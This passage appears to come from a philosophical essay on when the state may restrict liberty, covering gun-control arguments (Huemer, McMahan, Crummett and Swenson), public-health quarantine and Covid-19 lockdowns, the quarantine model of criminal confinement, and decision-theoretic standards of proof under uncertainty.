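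A high k also decides what happens when the evidence is poor. Among rich democracies, countries with fewer guns and stricter laws tend to have fewer homicides. Huemer's *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* reports that within the United States, places with stricter laws tend to have more crime. Each side says the other's comparison leaves out other causes. Some surveys suggest that Americans use guns in self-defence millions of times a year, but critics reply that a small share of false answers would produce a large overestimate of a rare event. Huemer judges the evidence inconclusive on most of these questions. An official following the expected-harm standard might still act on a best guess, but under Huemer's condition the presumption against infringing the right stands until someone shows a large benefit, so inconclusive evidence defeats a ban.

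The argument transfers only partly to other technologies. Huemer's k is high because he derives the right to a gun from the right not to be killed or assaulted. A hobbyist's radio gadget doesn't protect her life, so a legislature would presumably need a much smaller margin of benefit to take it away. Some philosophers also think it is a mistake to debate guns in terms of averages. *How to Think About the Gun Control Debate* (2019) argues that the question is whether guns are a reasonable means of resisting crime, so showing that gun ownership lowers average safety would not be enough to justify restrictions.

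### Whether each person is safer

Two critics of the argument, Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan, deny that a ban must infringe anyone's rights. Dixon wants to prohibit handguns, partly because of the total harm they cause. In *Handguns, Philosophers, and the Right to Self-Defense* (2011), he takes international data as powerful support for the view that guns increase homicide, and he insists that the people shot with legally available handguns also had a right to life. He adds that a prohibition sacrifices nobody for the common good, because it makes each person less likely to be murdered.

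McMahan's reasons have more to do with how one person's gun affects others. Turtle Talk's *Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he argues that criminals respond to an armed public by arming themselves better and shooting sooner. People who buy guns may gain some safety, but those who don't become steadily more vulnerable, which gives them a reason to buy guns too. Each purchase may be sensible for the buyer even though everyone would be safer if nobody had made one. On this view, people who appeal to self-defence mistake a means for an end. The right is meant to secure people against attack, so a policy that removes one means of defence but greatly reduces attacks respects its purpose.

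McMahan (2015), in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, tests this on prisons. Prisoners face a high risk of assault, guards cannot be everywhere, and the state forbids prisoners any weapon. Yet few people think that refusing them guns violates their rights. McMahan explains this by arguing that each prisoner can expect to be safer when all are unarmed and guarded. He notes that the murder rate in American local jails from 2000 to 2010 was 3 per 100,000, against 4.7 for the whole country in 2011. Buchanan and Stell, in *McMahan’s Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*, answer that prison authorities control their surroundings in a way no government controls a country. Alcohol bans, for example, work tolerably well in prisons, but Prohibition fed organised crime. At most, they say, McMahan has shown that people would be safer under a fully effective ban combined with fully effective policing,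 which no legislature can enact. This is a good objection to using prisons as evidence about gun laws, but a weaker one to the principle that a disarmed person has no complaint if the same policy leaves her safer.

The philosopher Chetan Cetty uses a related point to lower Huemer's k. In *Private Guns and Public Safety* (Blog of the APA, 2025), he argues that a handgun protects its owner only while threats are fairly rare and predictable, and that it is the state's job to keep them so. If easy access to guns makes the state less able to do that job, it also makes owning a gun less valuable for defence. Cetty concludes that defenders of strict rules need only show that easy access threatens public safety in this way, though he grants that the details matter and that wide ownership does not inevitably create such a threat.

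Huemer replies that weighing the rights of shooting victims against those of owners, as Dixon does, treats rights violations as something to be minimised. He argues that a town's right not to suffer riots does not permit its sheriff to frame anyone, and that a lifeguard's special duty to rescue swimmers does not permit him to force bystanders into dangerous water to help him.

Huemer answers the fear of armed neighbours by arguing that ordinary owners pose very little risk. Advocates of control often point out that most murder victims knew their killer, but Huemer notes that a victim's acquaintances may include his drug dealer or a fellow gang member, and says that most killers have criminal records. He asks readers how often they have seen an adult without a criminal record punch a relative in an argument, and infers that such people hardly ever shoot one. On this view, the people most likely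 to obey a ban are those whose guns were least dangerous, and the others could still easily get guns in a country with about 270 million of them. The statistics he cites here come largely from news and reference websites, so they are weak support for a claim so central to his argument. Even if the claim is right, a very small risk per owner, multiplied by tens of millions of owners, can still be a large number of deaths. The claim does support Hunt's complaint that most of the burden falls on people who contribute almost nothing to that total, and it gives some reason to doubt how much of the total a ban would remove.

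Huemer's best reply is that a ban might raise average security without making each person safer. If a woman's former husband has beaten her with his fists and outweighs her by 70 pounds, a law that disarms them both leaves her at his mercy. A man who walks home through gang territory gains nothing if the gang has no guns either, since its members outnumber him. A ban might make both of these people less safe, and they are the sort of people who buy guns for protection.

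### Expected security, given what the government knows

Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson accept this reply and try to defend the conclusion anyway. In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), they argue that a policy should be judged by whether it raises each person's expected security, given the information the government has. If officials cannot tell who will lose, a policy that makes people safer on average also improves everyone's chances as far as officials can know. Huemer's requirement that the benefits be many times greater than the harms would no longer apply.

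In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), the philosopher Caspar Hare recommends doing what is expectedly best for everybody. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five suitcases, and a sixth stands on a footbridge above the track. One of the six contains a person, and nobody knows which. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge stops the trolley, with a five in six chance of saving the person and a one in six chance of killing them, so anyone who cared about that person would push. Now suppose there are six such tracks, each with its own person, and that five of the people are on the tracks while one is on a bridge. It seems right to push at each track, whatever happens at the others, and therefore at all six, although doing so is certain to kill one person and save five. Hare argues that nobody whose chances were improved in this way has been treated without proper concern.

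Gun rules differ from the trolley cases in one awkward respect, which is that taking Abby's gun mostly protects other people, and she would be safest under a rule that disarmed everyone else. Crummett and Swenson answer with another case. Abby is about to receive a shotgun and Bob a rifle, and each has a 25% chance of surviving an attack. If someone switches the guns, each has a 75% chance. Giving both guns to Abby would raise her chance to 90% but cut Bob's to 5%. Switching is clearly right, and Abby cannot complain that she might have had both, because that would have been unfair to Bob. In the same way, they say, a citizen cannot judge a gun law by comparing it with a world in which she alone is armed. They also suggest that losing a gun may make many owners safer by lowering their own risk of suicide. Huemer regards that argument as paternalistic, and they reply that many suicides result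 from illness or a passing crisis rather than a considered choice.

An invented town shows where the argument works and where it fails. Of its 101,000 residents, 1,000 are threatened by someone stronger. The table gives the expected killings per year, assuming that exempted people's guns endanger nobody else.

| | No ban | Ban | Ban with an exemption for the threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 other residents | 10 | 6 | 6 |
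| 1,000 threatened residents | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The ban prevents four killings and causes two, so it meets the expected-harm standard but fails Huemer's. If officials know nothing about who is under threat, their estimate of each resident's risk falls from about 10.9 to 8.9 in 100,000, which satisfies Crummett and Swenson's condition. If officials have a list of the threatened residents, the ban fails that condition, because they would knowingly triple the risk to 1,000 people. In that case, the exemption is better for those people and for the town as a whole.

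Crummett and Swenson accept this result. They endorse DeGrazia's proposed exemption, under which people who can show a special need for self-defence may own a handgun after a demanding safety course. Many applicants would exaggerate or lie, so a woman's word cannot be enough, and some women in real danger will have no other evidence. If 600 of the threatened residents can prove their need and 400 cannot, expected killings among everyone left without an exemption still fall, from 10.4 to 7.2, but the 400 lose just as much as before. Crummett and Swenson compare such women to an unconscious patient who knows she is allergic to a drug that would save most people. Her doctor, who doesn't know, is right to give it. They are right about the doctor, but a government has more time and could often find out more. If officials' ignorance makes a ban easier to justify, the principle must also require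 them to look for the people the ban will harm, or they will have a reason not to.

Huemer raises a related objection. Suppose the sheriff prevents the riot by faking evidence against whoever owns a particular licence plate, without knowing who that is. As far as he knows, this lowers each resident's chance of suffering unjust harm, yet the frame-up still seems just as wrong. If his ignorance did make it permissible, it would be hard to say what he would have to learn for it to become wrong, since a name or a blurred photograph hardly seems enough. Crummett and Swenson say, about a different case, that people may have special reason to object to dying in a state's medical experiment rather than from disease, even if both deaths are equally bad for them. A similar reason might rule out the frame-up, but it would not obviously rule out a gun law.

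A deeper problem is that "each person's expected security" may have no single value. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* points out that a person's prospects under a policy can depend on how the person is described. Officials in the town know that the ban improves the prospects of the resident at 14 Mill Lane and worsens those of the resident whose former husband is most likely to attack her. These may be the same woman. Crummett and Swenson could say that only some descriptions count, and they discuss Hare's view that knowing someone, in the sense that matters, means knowing the details that make her life her own. But a government knows almost nobody in this way, including people on a list of those it has endangered. Their argument is therefore most convincing when the losers are scattered and hard to predict. Officials cannot defend a restriction to a whole category of people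 who predictably lose by pointing to the average, even if officials don't know those people's names.

### A burden without blame

Hunt's charge that a general restriction punishes the innocent is mistaken if taken literally, because a restriction does not condemn the people it burdens. He partly concedes this by putting "punishing" in quotation marks and offering "penalizing" as an alternative. The same reply weakens Huemer's example of the sheriff who frames an innocent man, because much of the horror of framing him is that a court will condemn him for something he did not do.

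The accomplice in the story wrongs the victim without blaming her for anything. A restriction can likewise wrong someone without punishing her, if it takes away her protection against a grave harm and puts nothing adequate in its place. DeGrazia replies that other people have a right not to be shot, and that neither right trumps the other, so each limits how far the other extends. This is sensible, and it supports his exemption for special need as much as it supports the restriction. Few other technologies raise the complaint so directly, though the security researchers who objected to Canada's device ban had a loosely related one, since other people rely on them to find faulty locks.

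The same rule can also burden people very unequally. Huemer remarks that he lives in a very safe place and hardly needs a gun, so a ban would burden him much less than the man in gang territory. Buchanan and Stell find it unfair that a ban would probably leave law-abiding people less safe than those who ignore it. Neither complaint depends on blame. An exemption or a milder rule may meet the first complaint, and people who obey the ban can reasonably ask the state to enforce it against those who don't. Making owners pay for the damage their guns do, as some philosophers propose, would distribute the burden differently.

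Lack of consent is a weaker ground for objecting. Many owners would refuse a restriction, but Crummett and Swenson argue that people who would in fact be safer under it cannot veto it, because their refusal would leave others in danger. Cetty adds that even libertarians who base the state's authority on consent usually accept its monopoly on force, and so have trouble rejecting rules needed to maintain it. But a person who knows that the restriction will leave her worse off can reasonably refuse it, and officials who impose it anyway owe her a justification that does not rely on her agreement.

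Huemer imagines that such a woman, turned away by a gun shop, buys a pistol illegally and goes to prison for it. She has now been punished, so the reply that restrictions do not blame anyone no longer works. Duff and Marshall hold that breaking a protective rule wrongs one's fellow citizens, but their account would support convicting her only if the rule's burden on her was reasonable. If she was one of the 400 who could not prove their need, a court that learns the facts at her trial knows something the legislature did not, and has a strong reason to accept those facts as a defence.

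## How does public health decide how much restriction is justified?

Public health officials sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong, and few philosophers object in principle. Early in 2020 the British government took the power to forcibly isolate people infected with the new coronavirus if they threatened public health. A passenger who caught the virus on a train could face two weeks alone in a hospital room. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Guide to the ethics of surveillance and quarantine for novel coronavirus* set out the ethical questions that such powers raise. Doctors isolate people who are infected and quarantine people who may be, but writers on ethics often use "quarantine" for both. The culpability standard would forbid both, since nobody deserves confinement for catching a disease.

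The justification must therefore lie in the harm that confinement prevents. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, says that the Nuffield Council, an independent British body, follows John Stuart Mill in holding that the state may override a person's choices to protect others but not for her own good. Duff's complaint that detention expresses distrust does not apply to a carrier, because she cannot decide to stop being infectious and a doctor who keeps her in hospital implies nothing about her character.

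The expected-harm standard permits quarantine easily, perhaps too easily. On its own, it would let officials treat a few carriers very harshly whenever enough other people gained a little safety, so writers on public health ethics have added conditions.

### Five conditions

*Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) sets out the best-known conditions for justifying a restriction. They apply whenever a health measure infringes a moral consideration such as liberty, privacy or fairness.

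1. Effectiveness: the measure must probably protect public health. In 2019 the World Health Organization advised against screening travellers at borders during influenza pandemics because such screening does not work, as Jamrozik (2022), in *Public health ethics*, reports. Screening would fail this condition even if it cost travellers only a few minutes.
2. Proportionality: the probable benefits must outweigh what the measure infringes. Byskov's example of a failure is isolating someone for days because she has a common cold.
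3. Necessity: officials must look for a less troubling way to reach the same goal. If paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as locking them up until they do, officials must pay them.
4. Least infringement: officials must keep the infringement as small as they can. A contact tracer who can warn a patient's colleagues without naming the patient should not name her.
5. Public justification: officials must explain the infringement to the people it affects and to the public. When American governors were deciding on distancing rules during the Covid-19 pandemic, Rieder, Barnhill and colleagues, a group of bioethicists, argued that the governors owed their constituents explicit reasoning about the values in conflict.

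Most of this resembles the courts' four-step test, except that Childress and colleagues use "proportionality" for the balancing step alone. Their main addition is public justification, which they defend as a way of treating citizens as equals and keeping their trust. It seems especially important in quarantine, because an official cannot justify confining a carrier by saying she brought it on herself.

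### Necessity and least infringement

In *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, Allen and Selgelid (2017) argue that the two conditions are the same. Detaining tuberculosis patients, for example, fails the necessity condition because an equally effective measure would burden them less. By definition, a measure is not the least infringing one if an equally effective alternative is less burdensome, so detention fails the least infringement condition too.

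Childress and colleagues hint at a way to separate necessity from least infringement, with necessity determining the kind of measure and least infringement its degree. Allen and Selgelid reply that differences of degree can become differences of kind, since a 1,000,000% tax on a soft drink is in practice a ban. A kind of measure that sounds milder can also be the greater infringement. They imagine a 20% tax on large sugary drinks that applies only in poor districts, and a nationwide ban that would prevent just as much obesity. The tax may well be worse, because it falls on people who are already badly off.

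Even as a single condition, it compares only equally effective measures. Allen and Selgelid imagine an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of cost, and a quarantine that produces 20 for 10. The campaign has a much better ratio of benefit to cost, but the quarantine does twice as much good, so the condition does not settle the choice. Settling it requires balancing the extra benefit against the extra cost. Moving from the campaign to quarantine adds 10 units of benefit for 9 of cost, so it is barely worthwhile. In the earlier example of a tool with a million users, moving from a licence to a ban failed the same comparison.

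Often nobody knows whether a milder measure would work as well. The bioethicist David Resnik argued that American bans on trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, might be unnecessary because education and labelling might be enough. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that people would very probably die while officials waited to find out. Childress and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes coercion, though they don't require officials to try every alternative first. Allen and Selgelid doubt this. People who want to delay a measure should also justify the harm the delay allows, and people who say a milder measure would work equally well should offer evidence.

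They are right about the second point. The first depends on whether failing to protect someone is as bad as confining an innocent person. Huemer thinks a state may infringe rights only to prevent far greater harm, so he would leave the burden where Childress and colleagues put it.

Allen and Selgelid also argue that the condition should apply only when officials are choosing one intervention for one specific goal. Quarantine slows the spread of a disease, while a larger supply of medicine helps people who already have it. Both protect public health, and it would be absurd to forbid quarantine because supplying medicine is less infringing. Canada's immobiliser standard and its planned device rules may be a similar case, since they would protect different cars.

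But officials could abuse this reading by defining each measure's goal so narrowly that no other measure shares it. The safeguard is to weigh each extra measure by what it adds to those already in place.

Allen and Selgelid suggest that officials ask how far a measure satisfies each condition, rather than treat the conditions as strict requirements. A measure's strength on one condition could then make up for weakness on another, and officials could take account of how confident they are in their estimates. But this would weaken the protection that strict requirements give individuals. If great effectiveness can compensate for an avoidable infringement, officials may override a carrier's complaint that the infringement on her was avoidable.

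### The ladder of interventions

In *Public health* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed an "intervention ladder", on which measures become more intrusive towards the top and need a stronger justification. The Council's *Responding to public health threats* (2022) adapts the ladder to Covid-19.

| Rung, from the top | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove choice | Stay-at-home orders |
| Restrict choice | Proof of vaccination for international travel |
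| Present safer behaviour as the norm | Messages urging people to keep wearing masks |
| Make safer behaviour easier | Financial help for infectious people who stay at home |
| Provide information | Infection figures for each area |
| Monitor | Surveillance for new variants |
| Do nothing | No new measure |

The Council advises officials to choose a rung by weighing the size of the harm and who will suffer it, the certainty of the evidence about both the disease and the remedy, the intrusiveness of the measure, and the views of the people affected. It gives no formula, but it plainly intends officials to consider these factors together. A minister might require masks on trains on fairly thin evidence, because a mask is a small nuisance. She would need much better evidence, or a much greater danger, to justify keeping families away from dying relatives in care homes. Like Allen and Selgelid,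 the Council expects the best policy to combine measures from several rungs.

The views of those affected are hard to collect in an emergency. Birch (2024), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, proposes that citizens' assemblies, meeting online if necessary, should judge whether a precaution is proportionate.

Byskov objects that the ladder measures how much freedom a person loses but neglects the value of that freedom. Counting lost options works when one rule keeps an infectious man away from work and another keeps him away from both work and his friends, because the second rule takes away everything the first does and more. It works badly for comparing freedoms of different kinds. A ban on sugary drinks in public buildings ranks near the top of the ladder because it removes a choice altogether, but Byskov doubts that buying such drinks is a valuable freedom in itself. He would ask whether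 a measure restricts freedoms that people have good reason to value.

Somebody has to decide which freedoms those are, and officials may treat a hobby such as taking radio gadgets apart as no more important than the choice of a soft drink. In *Snakes and ladders*, Dawson criticises how the Council presents the ladder. Allen and Selgelid's example of the tax on poor districts is also a problem for the ladder, since a measure from a lower rung can be the greater wrong. The ladder is a useful reminder to consider milder options, but it is an unreliable ranking of how much justification each measure needs.

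### What the Covid-19 pandemic showed

In spring 2020, as American states began to lift their distancing orders, Justin Bernstein and five colleagues published a six-step ethical assessment of reopening policies (reported by Medical Xpress, 2020). One of them, Ruth Faden, had helped write the Childress conditions. The group argued that epidemiology alone could not settle when and how to reopen. Bernstein and others returned to proportionality and uncertainty in the states' distancing policies in the first chapter of *Proportionality* (2026), edited by Biller-Andorno, März and colleagues.

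Much of the uncertainty was about how much the lockdown orders themselves had achieved. Infections usually fell after a lockdown, but Jamrozik cites research that attributes much of the fall in northern Italy and the United States to voluntary caution. In many places transmission had peaked before the order took effect. Crediting the whole fall to the order therefore overestimates its benefit.

The same correction applies to the costs, although critics of lockdowns mention this less often. If frightened customers were already avoiding restaurants, the order did not cause all of the restaurants' losses. *Reflections and Revisionism*, a review of the American response written six years later, acknowledges the orders' heavy economic, social and personal costs alongside the more than a million American deaths from the disease.

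In mid-2021 the Australian cities of Melbourne and Sydney faced outbreaks of closely related variants. Melbourne locked down quickly and strictly, while Sydney tightened its rules in steps. According to Jamrozik, the outbreaks grew at similar rates at first, but Melbourne went on to have a higher peak of cases per head, worse mental health and a longer period of coercive rules. Two cities can differ in many ways besides policy, so the comparison is weak evidence that strict lockdowns do harm, but it does count against the claim that a fast, strict lockdown always works better.

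The case against outdoor restrictions is stronger. By April 2020 Chinese data showed that the virus spread mainly indoors and that outdoor transmission was extremely rare. Police could nevertheless fine Australians around 5,000 dollars for meeting in a park. In August 2022 Jamrozik knew of no peer-reviewed report of outdoor transmission confirmed by genetic sequencing, though Australian health authorities had reported one case. Contact tracers may miss infections between strangers in a park more easily than infections within a family, so the true number was surely higher. But officials who want to fine people for meeting outdoors need some positive reason to think it dangerous. Jamrozik discusses Australia's outdoor rules in more detail in his chapter of the volume by Biller-Andorno and colleagues, and *It Didn't Have to be This Way* applies a similar standard to the ban on running in northern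 Italy in 2020.

Defenders of public health restrictions could borrow Duff and Marshall's argument for speed limits, that a simple rule works better than one that relies on each person's judgement. This is a good argument for a fixed limit on indoor guests, but it doesn't support a ban on meeting in parks, because allowing people to meet outdoors is just as simple a rule as forbidding it.

Officials in early 2020 could not have waited for good trials. März, Mouton-Dorey and colleagues (*Proportionality and evidence-based pandemic management*, 2022) accept that a serious threat can make it right to act before the evidence is sufficient, a view close to the precautionary principle. Jamrozik also accepts some early measures, provided that officials plan to collect evidence as they go. He thinks this matters most for mandatory measures, because they need the most justification, and he is disappointed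 that governments ran so few good studies. By his count, only two randomised trials had tested public masking against Covid-19 by 2022.

### Whether governments balanced properly

In *The Proportionality of Lockdowns*, the constitutional lawyer Kai Möller (2021) thinks that lockdowns passed the first three steps of the legal test fairly easily. He finds the mistakes at the fourth step, where governments should have weighed the benefits against the burdens. He writes mainly about Britain and Germany and identifies three faults in their public debate.

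The first was neglect of the harms of lockdown. Governments had plenty of models of how many people would die without one, but apparently none made a comprehensive estimate of the loneliness, lost schooling, domestic violence, delayed medical treatment and unemployment it would cause. Möller grants that such an estimate would have been very rough in spring 2020, but governments had time to make a better one by the following winter.

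Möller also complains that people treated the ages of the dead as taboo, although the average age was in the low 80s. If a man of 20 and a man of 90 were drowning and only one could be saved, Möller would save the younger man, even if an incurable cancer meant that both had five years left, because the younger man has had less chance to live a full life. Many people will share this judgement, but it is harder to apply to policy. An old person who dies alone in a care home also suffers a loss that counting the years already lived leaves out. Möller claims only that age should be considered, and does not conclude that lockdowns to protect the old were disproportionate.

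Finally, Möller argues against giving any one value absolute priority. He disagrees with people who said that saving lives must always come first, because societies tolerate deaths from flu and driving so that people can live their lives. A national mask rule that would save five people a year in Britain would, he says, obviously be disproportionate. He also disagrees with those who said that hospitals must never become overloaded, because he sees no reason why this one evil should outrank every other, including lasting damage to children.

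The argument about hospitals is stronger than Möller allows. When beds run out, more of the infected die, and so do more people with heart attacks and broken hips, so the harm from each extra infection rises steeply. Overload should therefore count heavily, but the harms of restriction still have to be weighed against it, so Möller's main objection holds.

The mask example depends on adding up small burdens across millions of people until they outweigh five deaths. A judge who compares people one at a time, asking who would lose most under each policy, might reach a different answer, because nobody's irritation with a mask is as bad as dying. The choice of method also affects the verdict on lockdowns. If officials add up the burdens, the total is enormous because a lockdown restricts everyone. If they compare individuals, they must weigh a patient's death against the worst things that a lockdown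 did to anyone, such as trapping a child with a violent parent. Möller does not judge the lockdowns, because nobody has supplied the facts about the burdens they imposed.

Governments can also do too little. *Incomplete assessments* applies proportionality both to policies that harm more than they help and to policies that come too late to protect people.

### What the state owes the people it restricts

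When people bear a burden for others' benefit and through no fault of their own, those who benefit have a duty to assist or compensate them, a principle Jamrozik calls reciprocity. For example, a waiter who stays at home for ten days to protect strangers loses ten days' wages. The Nuffield Council advises governments to reduce such financial obstacles, and Gable (2020), a legal scholar, wanted restrictions on movement to come with policies that relieve the communities they hit hardest.

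Help of this kind can also make coercion unnecessary. The waiter who can afford to stay at home may do so without an order, and the tuberculosis patients may finish their treatment without being detained. Officials who issue an order without first offering help have not really shown that the order was necessary.

Quarantine may harm people other than the person confined. Jamrozik mentions a randomised trial in which household quarantine reduced the spread of a respiratory virus at work but increased it within the quarantined households. A government that orders such a quarantine should perhaps offer workers hotel rooms, so that the risk does not shift from their colleagues to their families.

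Compensation makes a restriction fairer but doesn't reduce its total cost. In the example of the tool with a million users, the government could repay each owner the 100 dollars a year that a ban would cost her, which would largely remove the owners' objection under the culpability standard. But taxpayers would then bear the 100 million dollars a year, and the ban would still do worse than the licence. Some losses, such as missing a funeral, are also hard to make up for with money.

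A confined person also needs a way to challenge the decision. Jamrozik includes a right of appeal among his principles. Someone in quarantine could use it if a test showed they were no longer infectious. He notes that the common 14-day quarantine was often longer than healthy people needed. For general rules, März and colleagues ask officials to keep reviewing the evidence after a measure takes effect and to end the measure if it does not work.

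An end date makes this review harder to avoid, because the government must make the case for renewing a rule instead of leaving its opponents to make the case for repeal. Government plans made before 2020 allowed school and business closures only in severe pandemics and for a few weeks at most. Jamrozik thinks that two weeks of lockdown at the peak of the first wave may have been justified but that the prolonged lockdowns probably did more harm than good, especially once vaccines were available. German courts came to expect stronger justifications as the measures continued, though not consistently, according to *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*. März and colleagues describe a Hungarian law with no end date, passed in March 2020, that let the government set aside any law by decree during a "state of danger". The declared emergency ended in June, but the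 law was still in force two years later.

### Quarantine for dangerous offenders

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso extend this reasoning to crime. Both deny that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer for what they do, but they argue that this view does not require emptying the prisons.

1. Nobody deserves punishment, however terrible the crime.
2. The state may nevertheless confine a carrier of a dangerous disease, who is not to blame, because people have a right to defend themselves and others against serious threats.
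3. Some offenders are as dangerous to others as such a carrier.
4. The state may therefore confine those offenders on the same ground and within the same limits.

Under these limits, a prison may not be harsh for its own sake, just as a doctor may not make a carrier's room unpleasant to teach her a lesson. The state should try to rehabilitate the offender, as it should try to cure the carrier. Caruso adds that public health is mostly prevention, so a government that follows the model will spend more on reducing the causes of crime, such as poverty and untreated mental illness.

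Critics object that the model removes the upper limit on confinement. A retributivist judge can say that a man who has served ten years has received the punishment he deserved. Suppose he still has a one in ten chance each year of badly injuring someone. If that risk justified holding him in the first year, it seems to justify holding him in the eleventh and the thirtieth. What he has already suffered does not count, because he was not held as punishment. The objection is stronger for petty offenders. A compulsive shoplifter may be almost certain to steal again, and a rule based only on whether he will reoffend could keep him confined for life.

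Pereboom and Caruso reply with the condition of least infringement. The restriction must match the threat the person poses and be the mildest that gives adequate protection. The state may not quarantine people with colds or imprison a shoplifter, who might need only treatment or supervision. It must also release an offender as soon as he stops being a serious danger, which could be long before a retributivist judge would allow it. This answers the objection about petty offenders well, but many victims would hate one result: a man who murdered his business partner and is very unlikely to kill again might have to go free almost at once.

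Under the reply, the man who remains violent gets regular reviews and decent conditions but no release date. Pereboom and Caruso can fairly say that we would do the same with an incurable carrier of a lethal disease. But a blood test can show that a carrier has recovered, while a prisoner has no comparable way to show that he would behave well outside. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof at each review, because a prisoner who must prove that he is safe may never get out.

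Reciprocity raises another difficulty for the quarantine model. The philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that if offenders do not deserve confinement, the state must compensate them so generously that prison would become pleasant and stop deterring anyone, an arrangement he calls "funishment". A defender of the model can answer that a state owes a quarantined carrier treatment and reasonable comfort but not luxury, and that losing one's liberty is unpleasant even in a comfortable room.

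The analogy also allows the state, in principle, to confine a dangerous person who has committed no crime, since a doctor can isolate a carrier who has infected no one. Pereboom and Caruso resist this mainly because predictions of violence are poor, so the state would confine many harmless people for each attack it prevented. That is a good reason at present, but it would weaken if the predictions improved, whereas Duff's objection to detention does not depend on their accuracy.

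## How does an uncertain estimate change the answer under each standard?

Even if predictions of violence improve, a judge still has to decide how probable violence must be before she detains someone. That depends on how bad it would be to detain a man who would have hurt nobody, compared with releasing one who then stabs his neighbour. In the late 1960s two legal scholars, Kaplan and Cullison, separately worked out how to turn a comparison of such mistakes into a standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before a decision maker may act on it.

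### The probability needed to act

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, C the cost of acting when it is not, and M the cost of failing to act when it is. Someone who acts faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and someone who holds back faces p × M. Acting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + M).

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, C is 10 and M is 1, so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In a civil case the two mistakes may be equally bad, which gives a threshold of one half. The threshold falls below one half when missing a danger is the worse mistake. If missing it is fifty times as bad as a needless restriction,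 a probability above 1/51, just under 2%, is enough to justify restriction. An inspector who sees a 5% chance that a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide should then shut it off, although in nineteen cases out of twenty there will be no leak and a family will lose its heating unnecessarily.

The formula is easy to misuse because correct decisions also have costs and benefits. Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that Kaplan compared only the two errors, and that the legal scholar Laurence Tribe corrected him. C should be the difference in value between a needless restriction and rightly leaving someone alone, and M the difference between a missed danger and rightly acting on it. If a correct acquittal scores 0, a correct conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10, then C is 10, M is 2 and the threshold is 10/12, or 83%. This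 is eight points lower than the threshold from comparing only the errors, although a false conviction still counts as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, as in Blackstone's ratio. Published proposals that all keep this ratio give thresholds from 55% to 95%.

Jellema applies the corrected formula to an invented law that lets courts detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. He starts from a remark by the psychologist John Monahan that it might be better to confine ten harmless people for three days than to let one person go free to kill. This gives a threshold of about 10%, which Jellema considers far too low for two years' detention. He then treats a needless detention as 0.7 times as bad as a missed crime, and gets 52%. He chose this weighting partly because of his view about the threshold, which the weighting is supposed to justify. He acknowledges this, and the exercise is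 still useful because it shows anyone who wants a threshold near one half how they must weigh the two mistakes against each other.

Surveys do not settle how to weigh the two kinds of error. Scurich and John asked former mental patients and psychiatrists about the use of restraints in hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. In Kaplan's formula, these answers give thresholds for restraint of 99.3% and 12.5%. Owners of a risky device and victims of its misuse would probably disagree similarly.

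A threshold also does not fix how many mistakes of each kind a court will make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* points out that a court that convicts when guilt is 90% probable need not free nine guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. The ratio depends on who comes to trial. If the police charge only people caught in the act, there will be few false convictions at any threshold.

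### An uncertain number of misusers

Officials who restrict a technology can usually choose among several measures, and they are unsure both whether the danger exists and how large it is. In the invented case of the tool with a million users, the licence did best if 100 people a year misused it. If n people a year misuse it instead and the other figures stay the same, including 2 million dollars of damage for each misuse, the licence gains (0.8n − 20) million dollars a year and the ban gains (1.2n − 100) million.

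Doing nothing is best when the number of misusers, n, is below 25, the licence is best when n is between 25 and 200, and the ban is best above that. The ban does more good than harm once n passes about 83, but an official would still be wrong to impose it when n is between 83 and 200, because the licence is better.

Now suppose that n is unknown. It is 20 with probability 0.8, since most reports of misuse may be exaggerated, and 420 with probability 0.2. The mean is still 100. The table gives each measure's gain over doing nothing, in millions of dollars a year.

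| | If n is 20 | If n is 420 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence | −4 | 316 | 60 |
| Ban | −76 | 404 | 20 |

The licence is best on average, although another option would be better whichever number is true. An official who knew that n was 20 would do nothing, and one who knew that it was 420 would impose the ban. Acting on an estimate often has this result, so later learning that another option would have been better does not show that it was a mistake to choose the licence.

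The average is also the same as when n was known to be 100. Each extra misuser adds the same amount of damage, so only the mean number of misusers matters under the expected-harm standard. If damage rose faster than the number of misusers, as deaths rise faster than infections once an epidemic fills the hospitals, harm calculated from the average number would understate the average harm. The spread of the estimate would then favour a stricter measure.

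### What further information is worth

Someone who learned the true number before choosing would gain nothing when n is 20 and 404 million dollars a year when it is 420, for an average gain of 80.8 million. Choosing the licence without knowing n gains an average of 60 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 20.8 million dollars a year, which is the most officials should pay for it. Of this, 17.6 million comes from the chance of finding that a ban is needed and 3.2 million from the chance of dropping a pointless licence.

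Real studies make mistakes, so suppose a study reports the correct number nine times in ten, whichever number is true. If it reports 420, the probability of the high number rises from 20% to 69%, and a ban becomes the best choice. If it reports 20, the probability falls to 2.7%, and the expected number of misusers is about 31. That is still above 25, so the licence should stay. This study is worth about 10 million dollars a year, half as much as one that is always right.

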